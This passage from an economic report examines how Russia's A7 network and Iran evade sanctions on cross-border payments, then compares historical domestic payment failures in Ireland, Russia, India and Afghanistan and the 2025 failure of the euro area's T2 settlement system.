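A Russian importer pays A7 in roubles. A7 then pays the supplier through a shell company abroad, which it calls a sub-agent. The paperwork presents the sub-agent as the buyer, so the banks handling the payment don't see a Russian customer. A7 has hundreds of these sub-agents, according to the US Treasury, as reported in MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says*.

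The sub-agents need foreign currency, and Russian exporters are the obvious source. *Rosneft* (2026), an analysis of leaked A7 documents by the Robert Lansing Institute, a think tank, argues that income from oil sales by the state company Rosneft paid for other firms' imports. If so, A7 offsets exports against imports as Iran's exchange houses do, though with a state bank in charge.

Chassany, Cook and Stognei (2026), in *A Kremlin-backed forgery scheme moved $6.9bn through global banks*, report that A7 used forged documents on a vast scale to get payments through Standard Chartered, Citigroup and other banks. Their Financial Times investigation drew on hundreds of thousands of leaked documents, according to Stenlund (2026) in *Rysslands jättesvindel*.

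Standard Chartered had already paid about $1 billion in American penalties over sanctions, so it had good reason to be careful. Fear of penalties can persuade a bank to refuse customers it knows are Russian, but A7's documents were meant to keep banks from recognising them. Threatening a few large banks may therefore not close a whole economy's payments. Relying on deception is also risky for a payment service, because a bank that discovers it can close the account and freeze the money in it.

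Suppliers take a risk too. Thomas notes that a foreign company has to accept money from a stranger, possibly with false documents, and has little recourse if the payment goes wrong. Russian traders in online groups were also wary of A7's opaque methods, suspiciously low fees and roundabout routes. Traders can use other agents. OCCRP's June 2026 investigation *There Will Be No Trace* found Russian payment brokers advertising on the messaging app Telegram.

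### How much of Russia's trade A7 handles

A7 puts its share of Russia's cross-border payments at 19 percent. An anonymous business partner of the billionaire Roman Abramovich gave the Russian investigative outlet Proekt the other common estimate, about 15 percent. Abramovich's representatives deny that he is involved in A7. Neither estimate is an independent measurement, and other figures suggest a smaller share.

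| Basis of the estimate | Amount | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| A7's highest claim | More than $100 billion | 19% |
| Abramovich's business partner | Not given | About 15% |
| A7's total as of January 2026 | $91.5 billion | About 13% |
| Payments by sub-agents that FinCEN identified, January 2025 to June 2026 | More than $17 billion | Under 2% |

The amount in the first row comes from www1.ru's *Monopoly Money* (2026), which retells a Financial Times investigation. The last two amounts come from Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). The 13 percent implies total Russian trade of about $700 billion in 2025, and the last percentage is the $17 billion divided by 18 months of trade at that rate.

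A7's own figures are inconsistent. It claimed a total of more than 7.5 trillion roubles as of January 2026, but also claimed more than 10 trillion roubles of payments in 2025 alone. The company has reason to exaggerate, because a large turnover attracts customers and pleases the Kremlin.

FinCEN's figure is probably too low. A7 said in August 2025 that 78 percent of its import payments involved China, and American investigators would struggle to see a payment in yuan between two Asian banks. The true share of Russia's trade could be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent. Even 5 percent would be about $35 billion a year, far more than INSTEX or documented barter has ever handled.

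### Cash from the Moscow markets

Much of A7's money starts as banknotes. At Sadovod, a huge wholesale market in southeast Moscow, customers bring bags of roubles to payment brokers who work for A7. Rowley and Baghdasaryan calculate from internal records that A7 processed at least 283 tons of cash, worth more than $14 billion, between November 2024 and July 2025. It handled at least 58 metric tons in its busiest month, according to Meduza.

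The weight and the value are consistent only if the bags contained mostly large notes. Russia's largest note, for 5,000 roubles, weighs about a gram, so 283 metric tons of these notes would be worth about 1.4 trillion roubles, or $14 billion to $17 billion at the exchange rates of those months.

The cash total is harder to reconcile with A7's claims. In September 2025 Shor said A7 had handled more than 7 trillion roubles, about $86 billion, in less than a year. The cash amounts to about a sixth of that, yet Rowley and Baghdasaryan found that most of what A7 sent had untraceable origins. Either the records cover only part of the cash or Shor's total was much too high.

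Trucks take the banknotes to PSB, not to China, and the payments then go through intermediaries in Kyrgyzstan to Chinese suppliers, according to Ynet's *Israeli-born oligarch behind Russia's $14 billion sanctions-evading cash network linked to Iran* (2026). Cash hides who paid, which helps traders who want to avoid taxes as well as those who fear sanctions. The supplier still needs a bank, because a Chinese factory can't pay its workers in roubles.

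### The rouble stablecoin A7A5

A7 also has a token, A7A5, meant to stay worth one rouble. Old Vector, a company in Kyrgyzstan, issues it, and deposits at PSB are supposed to back each token. A customer can buy A7A5 with roubles and exchange it for USDT, the most widely used dollar stablecoin, which is easier to spend abroad.

The token's growth followed the closure of Garantex, a Russian crypto exchange that had kept operating for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it in 2022. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers, and Tether, which issues USDT, froze about $28 million held there. Garantex suspended its business. A successor called Grinex soon opened, gave former customers their balances in A7A5, and became a main market for the token. The United States sanctioned Grinex and Old Vector that August.

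In this case, exclusion caused difficulties for some weeks, and then a new exchange took over. Russian traders also learned from the freeze that holding USDT was risky. With A7A5, they could keep their money in a token that Tether doesn't control and buy USDT only when they were ready to pay.

Elliptic, a company that traces crypto payments, reported in January 2026 that A7A5 transfers had passed $100 billion in less than a year. Only about $500 million worth of tokens existed, so each one had moved some 200 times on average. The total doesn't show how much Russian trade A7A5 paid for, because it would also include transfers in which nobody bought anything. If a trader moves $1 million of tokens back and forth between two wallets in 100 transfers, the total rises by $100 million. Thomas reports that the Financial Times found A7A5 trades that didn't resemble normal trading.

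Narrower measures give much smaller amounts. Elliptic estimated that about $8 billion in stablecoins had moved through A7's probable wallets in 18 months, though even that may include transfers between those wallets. A7 also issued paper bills of exchange that holders can redeem for money or tokens. Elliptic counted 2,300 bills exchanged for A7A5, worth $8.6 million in total, or about $3,700 each on average.

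A7's internal records suggest that it used crypto partly to manage its own funds. TRM Labs' *The A7 Leaks* reports that A7's treasury team bought cash roubles with USDT at the Moscow markets. It concludes that crypto's actual role differed from the payment network A7 once promoted. This conclusion is fairly credible because TRM Labs sells crypto tracing services and would benefit if people thought crypto was central to sanctions evasion.

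### Who can freeze a token

Cryptocurrency's reputation for independence comes mostly from bitcoin, which has no issuer. But bitcoin's price changes too much for most invoices, so traders prefer stablecoins, which are issued by companies. Tether issues the stablecoin USDT, whose code lets the company freeze the tokens at an address by blacklisting it. Tether isn't an American company, but it keeps most of its reserves in US government debt and cooperates with American investigators.

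USDT is in one respect easier to control than bank money, because every holder depends on the same issuer, whereas a trader whose bank closes an account can apply to another bank. Exchanges can also exert control by refusing to convert tokens into bank deposits.

A freeze works only if investigators identify the address before the money moves on. Elliptic traced at least $507 million of USDT purchases to Iran's central bank, and Tether had frozen about $37 million, or 7 percent, of it. The central bank probably used much of the rest to support the rial or pay for trade.

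A7A5 avoids Tether's power to freeze tokens but is less useful than USDT. PSB and the Kyrgyz issuer won't freeze tokens at the US Treasury's request. But a factory in Guangdong has little use for a claim on roubles at a sanctioned bank, so somebody has to exchange A7A5 for USDT or yuan first. The trader is then exposed to Tether or to a bank, although for a shorter time.

### Iran's use of crypto

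Chainalysis, another tracing company, estimated Iranian crypto activity in 2025 at about $7.8 billion, while TRM Labs put it at about $10 billion. The companies infer who owns an address from patterns of transfers, and they don't always agree. These totals equal 8 to 10 percent of Iran's foreign trade, which is roughly $100 billion a year, but crypto can't have paid for that much trade because many Iranians buy tokens to protect their savings as the rial falls.

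Documented payments for oil are far smaller. The US Treasury accused two Iranians of arranging more than $100 million of crypto purchases for oil sales between 2023 and 2025, according to Mondaq. That is about 0.1 percent of Iran's oil exports over the three years. VOA, the American government broadcaster, reports that the two moved the crypto through front companies in several countries, so even this scheme relied on the kind of company that exchange houses use.

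Crypto may be better suited to collecting fees. Iran runs a digital maritime insurance scheme called Hormuz Safe, named after the strait through which much of the Persian Gulf's oil passes. The US Treasury says the scheme used BitBank, an Iranian crypto exchange, to transfer the payments it received to the Iranian government. A shipowner's bank would almost certainly refuse to send money to Iran, but an owner who wants safe passage has a strong reason to find another way to pay. A fee is also easier to pay in tokens because it is much smaller than the value of a tanker's cargo, which can exceed $150 million.

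On 17 September 2026 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the crypto exchange BitBank, its developer and three associates of Babak Zanjani, the financier who it says controls the exchange. The Treasury has also warned of secondary sanctions for dealing with Iranian crypto exchanges. In the same statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Iran's reliance on digital assets and shadow banking "further evidence" that the pressure was working. Iran may well have turned to crypto because it had lost better payment channels, but its crypto payments also show that it had partly replaced them.

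### Stablecoins in, a SWIFT transfer out

In October 2026 A7 announced A7 International, a service that lets companies and individuals pay foreign bills with crypto. According to Sputnik's *俄罗斯A7推出连接加密货币与银行转账的全球支付服务* (2026), a report by Russian state media, the customer sends USDT and A7 arranges a bank transfer over SWIFT. The supplier doesn't need a crypto wallet and can receive dollars, euros, yuan or Emirati dirhams.

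The table lists the steps in such a payment and who could refuse each one. Sputnik describes the start and the end, and the steps in between are inferred from how bank transfers work.

| Step | Who could refuse |
|---|---|
| The customer sends USDT to A7 | Tether, by freezing the tokens |
| A7 exchanges the USDT for money in a bank | The crypto exchange or dealer, and its bank |
| A company working for A7 orders the transfer | The bank that holds the company's account |
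| The money passes between banks | Any correspondent bank |
| The supplier receives the money | The supplier's own bank |

The supplier ends up with a balance at its own bank, as it would have before the sanctions. At least four of the five steps need a bank, and a dollar payment usually passes through a US bank. The service hides or replaces the sanctioned sender but doesn't change the rest of the payment system.

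A7 offers transfers in as little as one working day for a fee of 0.3 percent, or $3,000 on a $1 million invoice, which is much lower than the commissions of 2024. If banks or Tether froze more than three payments in every thousand, the losses would exceed A7's fee income unless customers bore them. So either A7 expects almost every payment to arrive, its state backers are willing to subsidise it, or few customers will actually get the advertised price.

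A more independent service would have to pay suppliers in something they could use without a bank. Some small Chinese exporters may accept USDT and pay their own suppliers with it, which would avoid the banks but leave them dependent on Tether, the company that issues USDT. But a factory that owes wages, taxes and electricity bills in yuan needs most of its income in a bank account, as do most companies large enough to supply machinery or medicine.

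### Sanctions on A7 and its expansion in Africa

The United States sanctioned parts of A7 in August 2025, and Britain and the EU also imposed sanctions that year. Payments continued because most of A7's affiliates were not on the lists, according to IntelliNews' *Cryptocurrency A7A5 powers a major sanctions evasion scheme*. IntelliNews also reported that a trading company set up by the Kyrgyz government seemed to be a key intermediary, and that A7 had helped design a way to pay for Russian gas after the United States sanctioned Gazprombank.

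On 1 October 2026 the US Treasury designated the whole A7 network a significant transnational criminal organisation and accused it of serving Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guards. FinCEN also proposed a rule that would prohibit fund transfers involving A7's sub-agents. A7 "categorically rejects" the claim that it worked with Iran and says it handles legitimate trade in consumer goods and commodities, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Blacklists Russia’s A7 Payment Platform Over Alleged Sanctions Evasion* (2026).

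The proposed rule is better aimed than the earlier sanctions because the sub-agents hold the accounts used to pay suppliers. A7 can form new companies cheaply, but opening accounts for them is harder once banks know what to look for, and the leaked documents and FinCEN's alert give banks more information. Some banks will probably also refuse honest small trading companies in the Emirates and Hong Kong.

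Africa offers A7 new customers and, possibly, new banks. The Moscow Times' *Sanctioned Russian Payments Firm A7 Opens Offices in Nigeria and Zimbabwe* (2026) reported in November that the company planned to expand into other African countries and to serve African importers and exporters as well as Russian firms. Thomas had already described the opening of the Nigeria and Zimbabwe offices a year earlier, with both countries' finance ministers present.

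If African traders used A7, it could offset more payments against each other and would need to move less money across borders. Political support may also help it get licences and local accounts. But banks in Nigeria, like those in Turkey, need correspondent accounts in New York to serve their other customers. Turkish banks dropped Russia's Mir cards within two weeks of an American warning, and a finance minister's welcome for A7 wouldn't protect a Nigerian bank from a similar warning.

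## When banks or cash fail inside a country

Sanctions mostly block payments across borders. An Iranian baker can still pay the miller by card, and the miller can still pay wages in rials. A failure of banks or cash inside a country would affect every wage and grocery bill. Ireland, Russia, India and Afghanistan have each gone without part of their domestic payment system for weeks or years, though none lost all of it.

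### How Irish cheques circulated without banks

Ireland's main banks, known as the Associated Banks, closed on 1 May 1970 in a dispute with their staff and did not reopen until 17 November. They took until February 1971 to work through the backlog. They held about 60 percent of the country's bank deposits and ran 640 branches. The banks that stayed open had few branches, mainly in Dublin, and were not full members of the cheque-clearing system. The Post Office Savings Bank had many branches but did not offer full current accounts.

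People went on writing cheques that nobody could cash at a bank. Suppose a factory owes a worker £25 in wages but has no banknotes, because its customers pay by cheque. The local pub has plenty of banknotes and nowhere to deposit them. The publican gives the factory £25 in notes in return for a cheque, the factory pays the worker, and the worker spends the money in the pub. The publican now has the notes back, along with an uncleared cheque for £25. If this happens every week for 28 weeks, the publican will hold £700 in cheques and have to hope that the factory can honour them.

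Krueger (2018) explains in *Money and Credit* that cheques therefore paid for goods directly and also moved cash from businesses with too much to businesses with too little. Without these transfers, notes would have piled up in shops and pubs while factories ran out. About 90 percent of the manufacturers and builders surveyed by Ireland's central bank normally paid most of their wages in cash.

Shopkeepers and publicans decided whose cheques were good. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) quotes a publican near Dublin who held cheques for thousands of pounds and was not worried. "I deal only with my regulars", he said. The department store chain Dunnes did not know most of the people who asked it to cash cheques, and an official there said the staff had to "play it by ear".

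It isn't clear how often cheques passed from hand to hand like banknotes, because nobody counted. The central bank concluded that the first recipient usually kept them. Krueger thinks this understates their role, because a few cheques from well-known firms could have paid for a great deal. As an illustration, if only one cheque in ten circulated, but each of those was used for nine payments, they would account for half of all payments by cheque.

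During the Irish bank closures, people relied on cash and the banks that stayed open, as well as on trust. They expected the closure and withdrew large amounts of cash beforehand. British pounds, which were worth the same as Irish ones, circulated more widely, rising from about £5 million to £40 million during the closures. Deposits at the smaller banks that stayed open grew by £100 million, or 70 percent. A popular version of the story, which The Irish Times' *‘Of course I remember the bank strikes,’ my mother says* (2025) retells, is instead that people who trust each other don't need money.

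### Why the cheques could not have gone on forever

Krueger argues that this system would have broken down if the strike had lasted much longer. A trader who accepts cheques and writes them will be able to pay everyone when the banks reopen only if

(1 − *f*) × *R* + *B* ≥ *W*

where *R* is the value of the cheques received, *f* is the share of them that will bounce, *B* is the trader's reserve of deposits, cash and permitted overdraft, and *W* is the value of the cheques written. For a trader who writes as much as he receives, the condition becomes *B* ≥ *f* × *W*. The reserve stays the same while the pile of cheques grows, so every such trader eventually reaches a limit. A shopkeeper with £300 in reserve who takes in and pays out £1,000 of cheques a month, 5 percent of them bad, reaches it after six months.

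A careful shopkeeper would respond by writing fewer cheques than he received. But every cheque one person writes is received by somebody else, so not everyone can do this at once. If they all tried, they would buy less from each other, each would receive less than expected, and spending would fall further.

Ireland may have been getting close to that point. About 60 percent of the retailers surveyed either did not know how much longer they would have accepted the closed banks' cheques or would have done so only for a limited time. It was also getting harder to judge whose cheques were sound, because even an honest plumber with plenty of work increasingly depended on his customers' cheques being good.

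Norman and Zimmerman put the backlog of uncleared cheques at more than £3,000 million, while Krueger, citing the central bank, gives 5,000 million, almost three times Ireland's annual output. Both figures are much higher than what people owed on balance, since most had received cheques as well as written them.

When the banks reopened, they settled the backlog partly by lending. Their loans to the private sector rose by about 21 percent between February 1970 and April 1971, from £456 million to £550 million. Krueger argues that many more cheques would have bounced if the banks had been less generous with overdrafts. The central bank thought the banks had little choice, because refusing would have disrupted the economy. Most firms still had more bad debts than usual, and bankruptcies were unusually high. The press reported that the police were investigating 750 cases of fraud, ten times the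 normal number, though most of the sums were small. By the next long strike, in 1976, some publicans had become more cautious about cheques, and one hung up a banner saying he would not cash them.

The informal system depended on the banks even while they were shut. People accepted cheques because they expected a bank to honour them eventually, and the banks then covered part of the shortfall.

### What the strikes did to output

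The Irish economy kept growing in 1970, though more slowly. During the bank dispute, the Confederation of Irish Industry heard of no firm that had to stop production because of it. Fewer than 10 percent of the manufacturers surveyed cut imports because of payment problems, and slightly under 20 percent cut or postponed investment. But 60 percent of firms had to divert staff to finding cash and handling cheques. A builder with ten employees told a reporter that he would have had 30 without the dispute, and that he spent Wednesday to Friday of each week scraping together their wages.

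A cement strike also held back construction that year, so the bank dispute can't explain the whole slowdown. In October 1970 the Irish government told parliament that it could not separate the dispute's effect on trade from that of other causes, according to the Oireachtas' *Bank Dispute* (1970).

The economist Antoin Murphy's 1978 article "Money in an Economy without Banks" became the standard account. Murphy described how a huge network of credit and debt let people keep trading smoothly, and tested this by comparing retail sales with their usual trend. Later writers disagree about what the test showed. Norman and Zimmerman say it found no evidence of harm to retail sales in 1970. Krueger says sales were significantly lower in two of seven months. Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026), in *Banks and the Economy*, say sales fell significantly below the expected level during the strikes of 1966,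 1970 and 1976. Retail sales also would not reflect much of the damage to investment and foreign trade.

Horgan and colleagues studied the 1966 strike, which closed more than 99 percent of commercial bank branches for three months. They found two forecasts made before it began, one of them a confidential paper in a research institute's archive. The forecasts were for growth of 3.5 and 3.8 percent in 1966, but actual growth was 0.8 percent, the lowest of the decade. Investment fell by 3 percent, although the forecasters had expected it to rise by 5 or 6 percent.

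If the whole year's shortfall of 3 percentage points had occurred during the three months when the banks were shut, output in those months would have been about 12 percent below normal. The quarterly figures show a much smaller drop. Output fell by 0.7 percent in the second quarter, to about 3 percent below its statistical trend. It stayed below that trend for another six quarters, so much of the loss may have come after the banks reopened. Banks became more cautious, and loans fell from 50.3 to 47.8 percent of their assets during 1966. But a 47-day strike by British seamen that summer may also have reduced output, and one statistical trend is weak evidence of such a long loss.

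Newspaper reports from 1966 give a better idea of how the damage happened. Cash was getting scarce within a month, and by mid-June, about six weeks into the strike, some firms were offering 6 percent interest to get it. One-shilling coins, needed for gas meters, reportedly sold for one shilling and threepence, a premium of 25 percent. Batchelors, which made baked beans, had five employees who only cashed cheques around the country. A Dublin department store stopped selling furniture to strangers by cheque. Many livestock markets closed until the strike ended, probably because a farmer selling cattle to a dealer from another county had no local publican to vouch for the buyer.

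Most of this is friction. The cattle markets came closest to a halt, because they brought together strangers and large sums.

Foreign suppliers were also less patient than Irish shopkeepers. The Irish Times' *May 19th 1970* reports that cash was draining out of the country by the third week of the 1970 strike. The Bank of England let a few Irish exporters draw on the Bank of Ireland's account in London, and the Irish government set up a scheme to pay for essential imports. An official of the Irish Export Board said in October that the scheme had helped but that a longer dispute could harm the economy. Domestic credit could not replace supplies from abroad, and Ireland was lucky that its main trading partner wanted to help.

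### Barter and offsets in Russia

Russian factories in the 1990s had working banks and could legally use cash, but many had very little money in the bank or in cash. Barter and similar arrangements grew from less than 10 percent of industrial revenue in 1992 to around 50 percent in 1998, according to *Barter and Arrears in Russia* (Mumssen 2000), a paper for the International Monetary Fund. Estimates vary with the survey and its definition of barter. PONARS Eurasia's *The Russian Barter Debate* puts the share at 50 to 70 percent in early 1998.

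Much of this took the form of debt offsets and promissory notes rather than a simple exchange of goods. Suppose a steel mill owes a power company 10 million roubles, the power company owes a machinery factory the same amount, and the factory owes the same to the steel mill. The three can cancel all 30 million roubles of debt without using any money, which Russians called an offset. Firms also paid with *veksels*, promissory notes that the recipient could sometimes pass on to someone else.

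An offset works only if the debts form a closed circle. The steelworkers are outside it because they want bread and the bakery does not need steel. PONARS Eurasia reports that barter left many firms with too little cash to pay salaries and taxes. Overdue debts of all kinds rose from 20 percent to almost 50 percent of national output between 1992 and 1998.

Governments encouraged the practice by accepting goods in place of taxes. In 1997, at least a quarter of the federal budget's revenue was not paid in money. For example, a factory might owe its region 1 million roubles in tax and deliver trucks that it could have sold for only 700,000. If the region writes off the whole debt, the factory receives a hidden subsidy of 300,000 roubles, and the region gets trucks instead of money to pay its teachers. Some of this overpricing was deliberate support for struggling factories, and some came from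 private deals between managers and officials.

Economists disagreed about the main cause of barter. Some blamed tight monetary policy, which had left firms short of cash and bank loans. *Barter in Russia* describes the opposing view, that barter resulted from firms' failure to restructure. The remedy depended on the cause, since more money would help a sound firm that was short of cash but would only delay the failure of a hopeless one. *Determinants of Barter in Russia* (2000), which used a large survey of firms, found support for both views. Barter was associated with a lack of cash, and particularly with overdue debts, but it also carried hidden subsidies and slowed restructuring. Guriev and Kvassov (2000), in *Barter for Price Discrimination?*, add that firms with few competitors could use barter to charge customers different prices.

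Mumssen considers the costs of barter very large and its overall benefits marginal. Barter prices were usually higher than cash prices, and someone had to find a buyer for the goods. Firms' accounts became so hard to read that outsiders would not lend to them, which made them rely on barter even more. Even profitable firms had to accept goods if their main customers offered nothing else.

Russia's output fell by roughly 40 percent between 1990 and 1998, but barter can explain only part of the fall. Central planning had begun to collapse before barter became common, and many firms that bartered at home still earned cash from exports. The Russian case is therefore a poor measure of how much a payment failure reduces output. It does show that large factories can operate for years with half their sales outside the monetary system if they pay workers late.

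The Irish used cheques instead of turning to barter partly because shopkeepers had reason to trust a customer's promise to pay. They usually knew the customer and could go to court if a cheque bounced. Russian courts were poor at enforcing contracts, and managers could often ignore their creditors, so a supplier had good reason to take a truckload of tyres today over a promise of money next year.

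### India's missing banknotes

On 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India's 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86 percent of the currency by value. People could deposit the old notes at banks, but the government had kept the plan secret and printed few replacements. Usable currency fell by 75 percent overnight and took months to recover.

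India had lost its cash, but its banks stayed open and people could still spend their deposits by cheque or card, roughly the opposite of what happened in Ireland. But many Indians worked and shopped where nobody took cards. The informal economy of small, unregistered businesses accounted for 81 percent of employment and 44 percent of output. KCUR (2019) reports that people left work to queue at banks.

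National statistics were a poor guide to the damage because India's quarterly output figures estimated the output of informal businesses mainly from the performance of formal ones. Oil prices, the monsoon and the American election also affected the economy around the same time. *Cash and the Economy*, by Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, therefore compared more than 500 districts.

They used central bank records to calculate how much currency each district had in December 2016 as a share of what it had before. The median district had 42 percent. A district near the top of the range had 70 percent, and one near the bottom had 22 percent. (One passage gives 33 percent for the last figure, but only 22 percent fits the rest of the results.) Since no official monthly data on district output exist, they used a household survey of employment and satellite measurements of light at night, which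 dims when shops close early and factories cut evening shifts. In simplified form, their equation is

change in ln(activity) = a + β × ln(share of currency remaining) + error

This comparison measures the effect of the cash shortage only if the new notes did not go first to districts that were about to do better anyway. That assumption seems reasonable for the first two months. Few officials had known of the plan, so the central bank could not have studied local needs in advance, and it adjusted its allocations only in early 2017. Before the new notes were issued, the districts that later received few of them had also been growing about as fast as the others.

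The estimated β is 0.12 for night lights and 0.034 for employment. Earlier research suggests that output changes by about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent change in night lights. The table applies these numbers to three districts.

| Currency remaining in December 2016 | Night lights | Implied output | Employment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | −4% | −1.3% | −1.2% |
| 42% | −10% | −3.1% | −2.9% |
| 22% | −17% | −5.3% | −5.0% |

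The last two columns agree, which is good evidence because a satellite and a household survey are unlikely to share the same errors. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues add up all the districts and conclude that economic activity in November and December was at least 3 percent lower than it would have been with a normal supply of cash, which took about 2 percentage points off growth for the quarter. Bank credit was at least 2 percent lower. Deposits had risen, so banks had money to lend, and credit probably fell because businesses wanted to borrow less. Most of these effects faded within a few months as new notes arrived.

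They treat the national figures as minimums because districts trade with each other. If shoppers in a district with no cash stop buying shirts from a factory in another district, the factory's district suffers too, and the comparison misses that part of the loss. Chaurey, Kim and Krishna (2024), in *Liquidity Shocks and Firm Exports*, found a related spillover in which exporters with little direct need for cash exported less when their customers inside India ran short of it. However, almost every district lost a lot of currency, so the national estimate depends on assuming what would have happened in a district that lost none.

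A loss of three-quarters of the usable currency thus reduced output by only a few percent. People switched to other ways of paying. Between October and December, card payments in shops rose about sixfold and payments from e-wallets (prepaid accounts on a phone) doubled. Both rose most where cash was scarcest. Some shopkeepers probably also gave credit or quietly accepted the old notes, which banks would still take until the end of December. These substitutes needed working banks and phone networks, so India's experience is weak evidence of what would happen if a country lost cash and electronic payments together.

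### Afghanistan after August 2021

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, Afghanistan lost much of its payment system and most of its foreign aid within days. The United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and other countries froze about $2 billion more. Foreign correspondent banks stopped handling Afghan payments. The Taliban had been under sanctions for years, and banks could not tell whether paying a tax or an electricity bill in Kabul now counted as dealing with them.

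Afghan banks also ran short of banknotes. Afghanistan has its currency printed in Europe, and new notes did not arrive until late 2022. The regular flights of dollar notes that the central bank had relied on also stopped. To prevent a run, the central bank limited households to withdrawals of about $200 a week, and later $400. At the first limit, withdrawing $5,000 could have taken about six months, provided the branch had cash each week.

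The World Bank estimated that output fell by about 21 percent in 2021 and a further 6 percent in 2022, about 26 percent in total. In its household survey at the end of 2021, more than a third of families said they did not have enough income for food, about twice the share in May. United Nations agencies classed almost 23 million people, more than half the population, as acutely short of food that winter. Many teachers and health workers went months without pay.

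### Hawala and the flights of dollar notes

Afghans had long used hawala, which moves money through dealers who trust each other. Suppose a worker in Dubai gives a dealer there $200 to send to a sister in Herat. The dealer messages a partner dealer in Herat, who pays the sister from cash on hand. The Dubai dealer now owes the Herat dealer $200. They can cancel the debt when a merchant in Herat wants to pay $200 to a supplier in Dubai. The merchant gives the money to the Herat dealer, and the Dubai dealer pays the supplier.

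Individual payments by this method don't need a bank, and it was already normal in a country where only about one adult in ten had a bank account. Importers used it to pay for food and fuel after the banks lost their correspondent banks abroad. But the dealers, like the Irish publicans, can't create banknotes. If more people want to send money into Herat than out of it, the dealer there runs out of cash until someone brings in notes or goods. Aid agencies had this problem because they needed to bring in large sums and had nothing to send back.

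From December 2021, the United Nations flew dollar notes into Afghanistan to pay for aid work. It had brought in about $1.8 billion by January 2023, and it kept the money in a private bank to keep it out of the central bank. The afghani had lost about a third of its dollar value by mid-December 2021 and recovered most of that loss by the following summer. The flights probably helped, but because they brought aid and cash together, the recovery doesn't show which Afghanistan had needed more.

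In February 2022 the US Treasury issued a licence that allowed nearly all ordinary business with Afghanistan, including payments to its government. Most foreign banks still stayed away, as they had from Iran after 2016. The Afghan market was too small to justify the cost of checking each payment.

### Lost payments or lost aid

Before August 2021, Afghanistan received about $8 billion a year in foreign grants, including military aid. These grants equalled roughly 40 percent of its output and paid for about three-quarters of public spending. In 2022, donors gave a little over $3 billion for humanitarian work. The drop of about $5 billion equalled roughly a quarter of the economy, close to the whole fall in output. The two figures match partly by coincidence, since some military aid had paid for foreign equipment and never entered the Afghan economy. A severe drought in 2021 also reduced harvests.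 Still, losing so much income would have made Afghanistan much poorer even if its banks had worked perfectly.

Evidence from trade supports the same conclusion. The World Bank's market surveys found that food and other basic goods were generally available in shops, so importers could still pay for them. Afghan exports roughly doubled to about $1.9 billion in 2022, helped by coal sales to Pakistan, even though the reserves were still frozen and most correspondent banks had not returned. People went hungry mainly because they lacked income, not because importers couldn't pay foreign suppliers.

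Payment failures caused more of the damage in the first few months. In late 2021, Afghan firms told the World Bank that they had laid off more than half their workers on average. They most often blamed weak demand, but many also cited the restrictions on banks. Charities could not get donations held in accounts abroad to their staff. Families also went hungry because their savings were stuck in Kabul banks, even if nearby shops had food. These cases are halts in the strict sense, because the money existed and no fee would have released enough of it in time.

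The loss of aid probably caused most of the fall in output, and the payment failure probably made the first winter considerably worse. No one can reliably measure how much each contributed, because cutting off payments also cut off some of the remaining aid.

### What kept people trading

The four countries differed most in what they had left after the failure.

| | Ireland, 1970 | Russia, 1990s | India, 2016 | Afghanistan, 2021–22 |
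|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Existing notes, plus British ones | Available, but scarce in industry | A quarter left overnight | Scarce until flights began |
| Credit between acquaintances | Widespread, through cheques | Offsets and unpaid bills | Some shop credit, plus cards | Hawala and family loans |
| Courts | Working | Weak | Working | Disrupted by the change of regime |
| Outside supply | Mostly continued | Continued | Continued | Continued for those who could pay |
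| Fall in output | Small, cause uncertain | Large, mostly other causes | At least 3% for two months | About 26% over two years, mostly lost aid |

Afghanistan's economy came closest to a halt. Millions of people could not get enough food, and many public employees could not get their wages. Even so, goods kept crossing the border and markets stayed open.

Credit between acquaintances was the most adaptable substitute, but it still depended on banks, courts or cash. Irish cheques were worth accepting because the banks would reopen and the courts were working, and hawala dealers needed banknotes to pay out. Credit was weakest between strangers, as at the Irish cattle markets. A modern city relies on trade between strangers much more than a small Irish town did in 1970, and few of its shopkeepers know their customers well enough to judge a cheque.

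Indians needed a few weeks to switch to cards, and in Ireland in 1966 retail sales suffered most in the first two months, so a longer failure would have done less damage per month than the early damage implied. But unpaid cheques became riskier every week. An economy without banks might therefore do badly at first, recover as people found substitutes, and then get worse again as debts built up. No country has gone without its main banks for long enough to show whether its economy would eventually halt.

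## Sudden electronic outages and the fallbacks in place

Electronic payments can fail without notice and leave people with only the cash they have that day. By contrast, Irish people had enough warning to withdraw cash before the banks closed in 1970, and Indians still had their bank accounts when they lost most of their banknotes. Past electronic outages have lasted hours or days, so they are better evidence of what happens on the first day of an outage than in the first month.

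### A day without Europe's settlement system

On Thursday, 27 February 2025, two linked systems run by the euro area's central banks failed. T2 settles large payments between banks, and T2S settles trades in shares and bonds. Together they handle more than €3 trillion a day, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). T2S went down just after 8 a.m. and T2 at 10:15, according to the European markets regulator in ESMA's *On the treatment of settlement fails*. Settlement resumed at about 6 p.m., so T2S was out for roughly ten hours and T2 for eight. (The European Central Bank's annual report gives these durations the other way round, which doesn't fit the starting times.)

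The cause was a storage component that failed at the same time as the mechanism meant to take over from it. The supplier called this combination unprecedented, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. Technicians first suspected a database error and feared that switching to the backup site would copy it there, so they left a working backup unused until late afternoon.

At 11:30 the central banks opened an emergency channel for critical payments, which banks had to enter by hand. Only a few dozen went through, according to Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). The ECB counted an average of 431,067 payments a day in T2 in 2025. If each took two minutes to enter by hand, a normal day's payments would take about 1,800 people eight hours.

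More than 15,000 Greeks, most of them elderly or poor, received their welfare payments late. Many salaries and pensions in Austria were also late. The money still arrived, because staff worked overnight to clear most of the queue. The economist Alistair Milne told Reuters that if the failure had lasted until the following day, when many public employees and pensioners were due to be paid, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers before the money arrived. The banks would have been giving credit on trust, as Irish publicans did, but with much more knowledge of their customers' finances.

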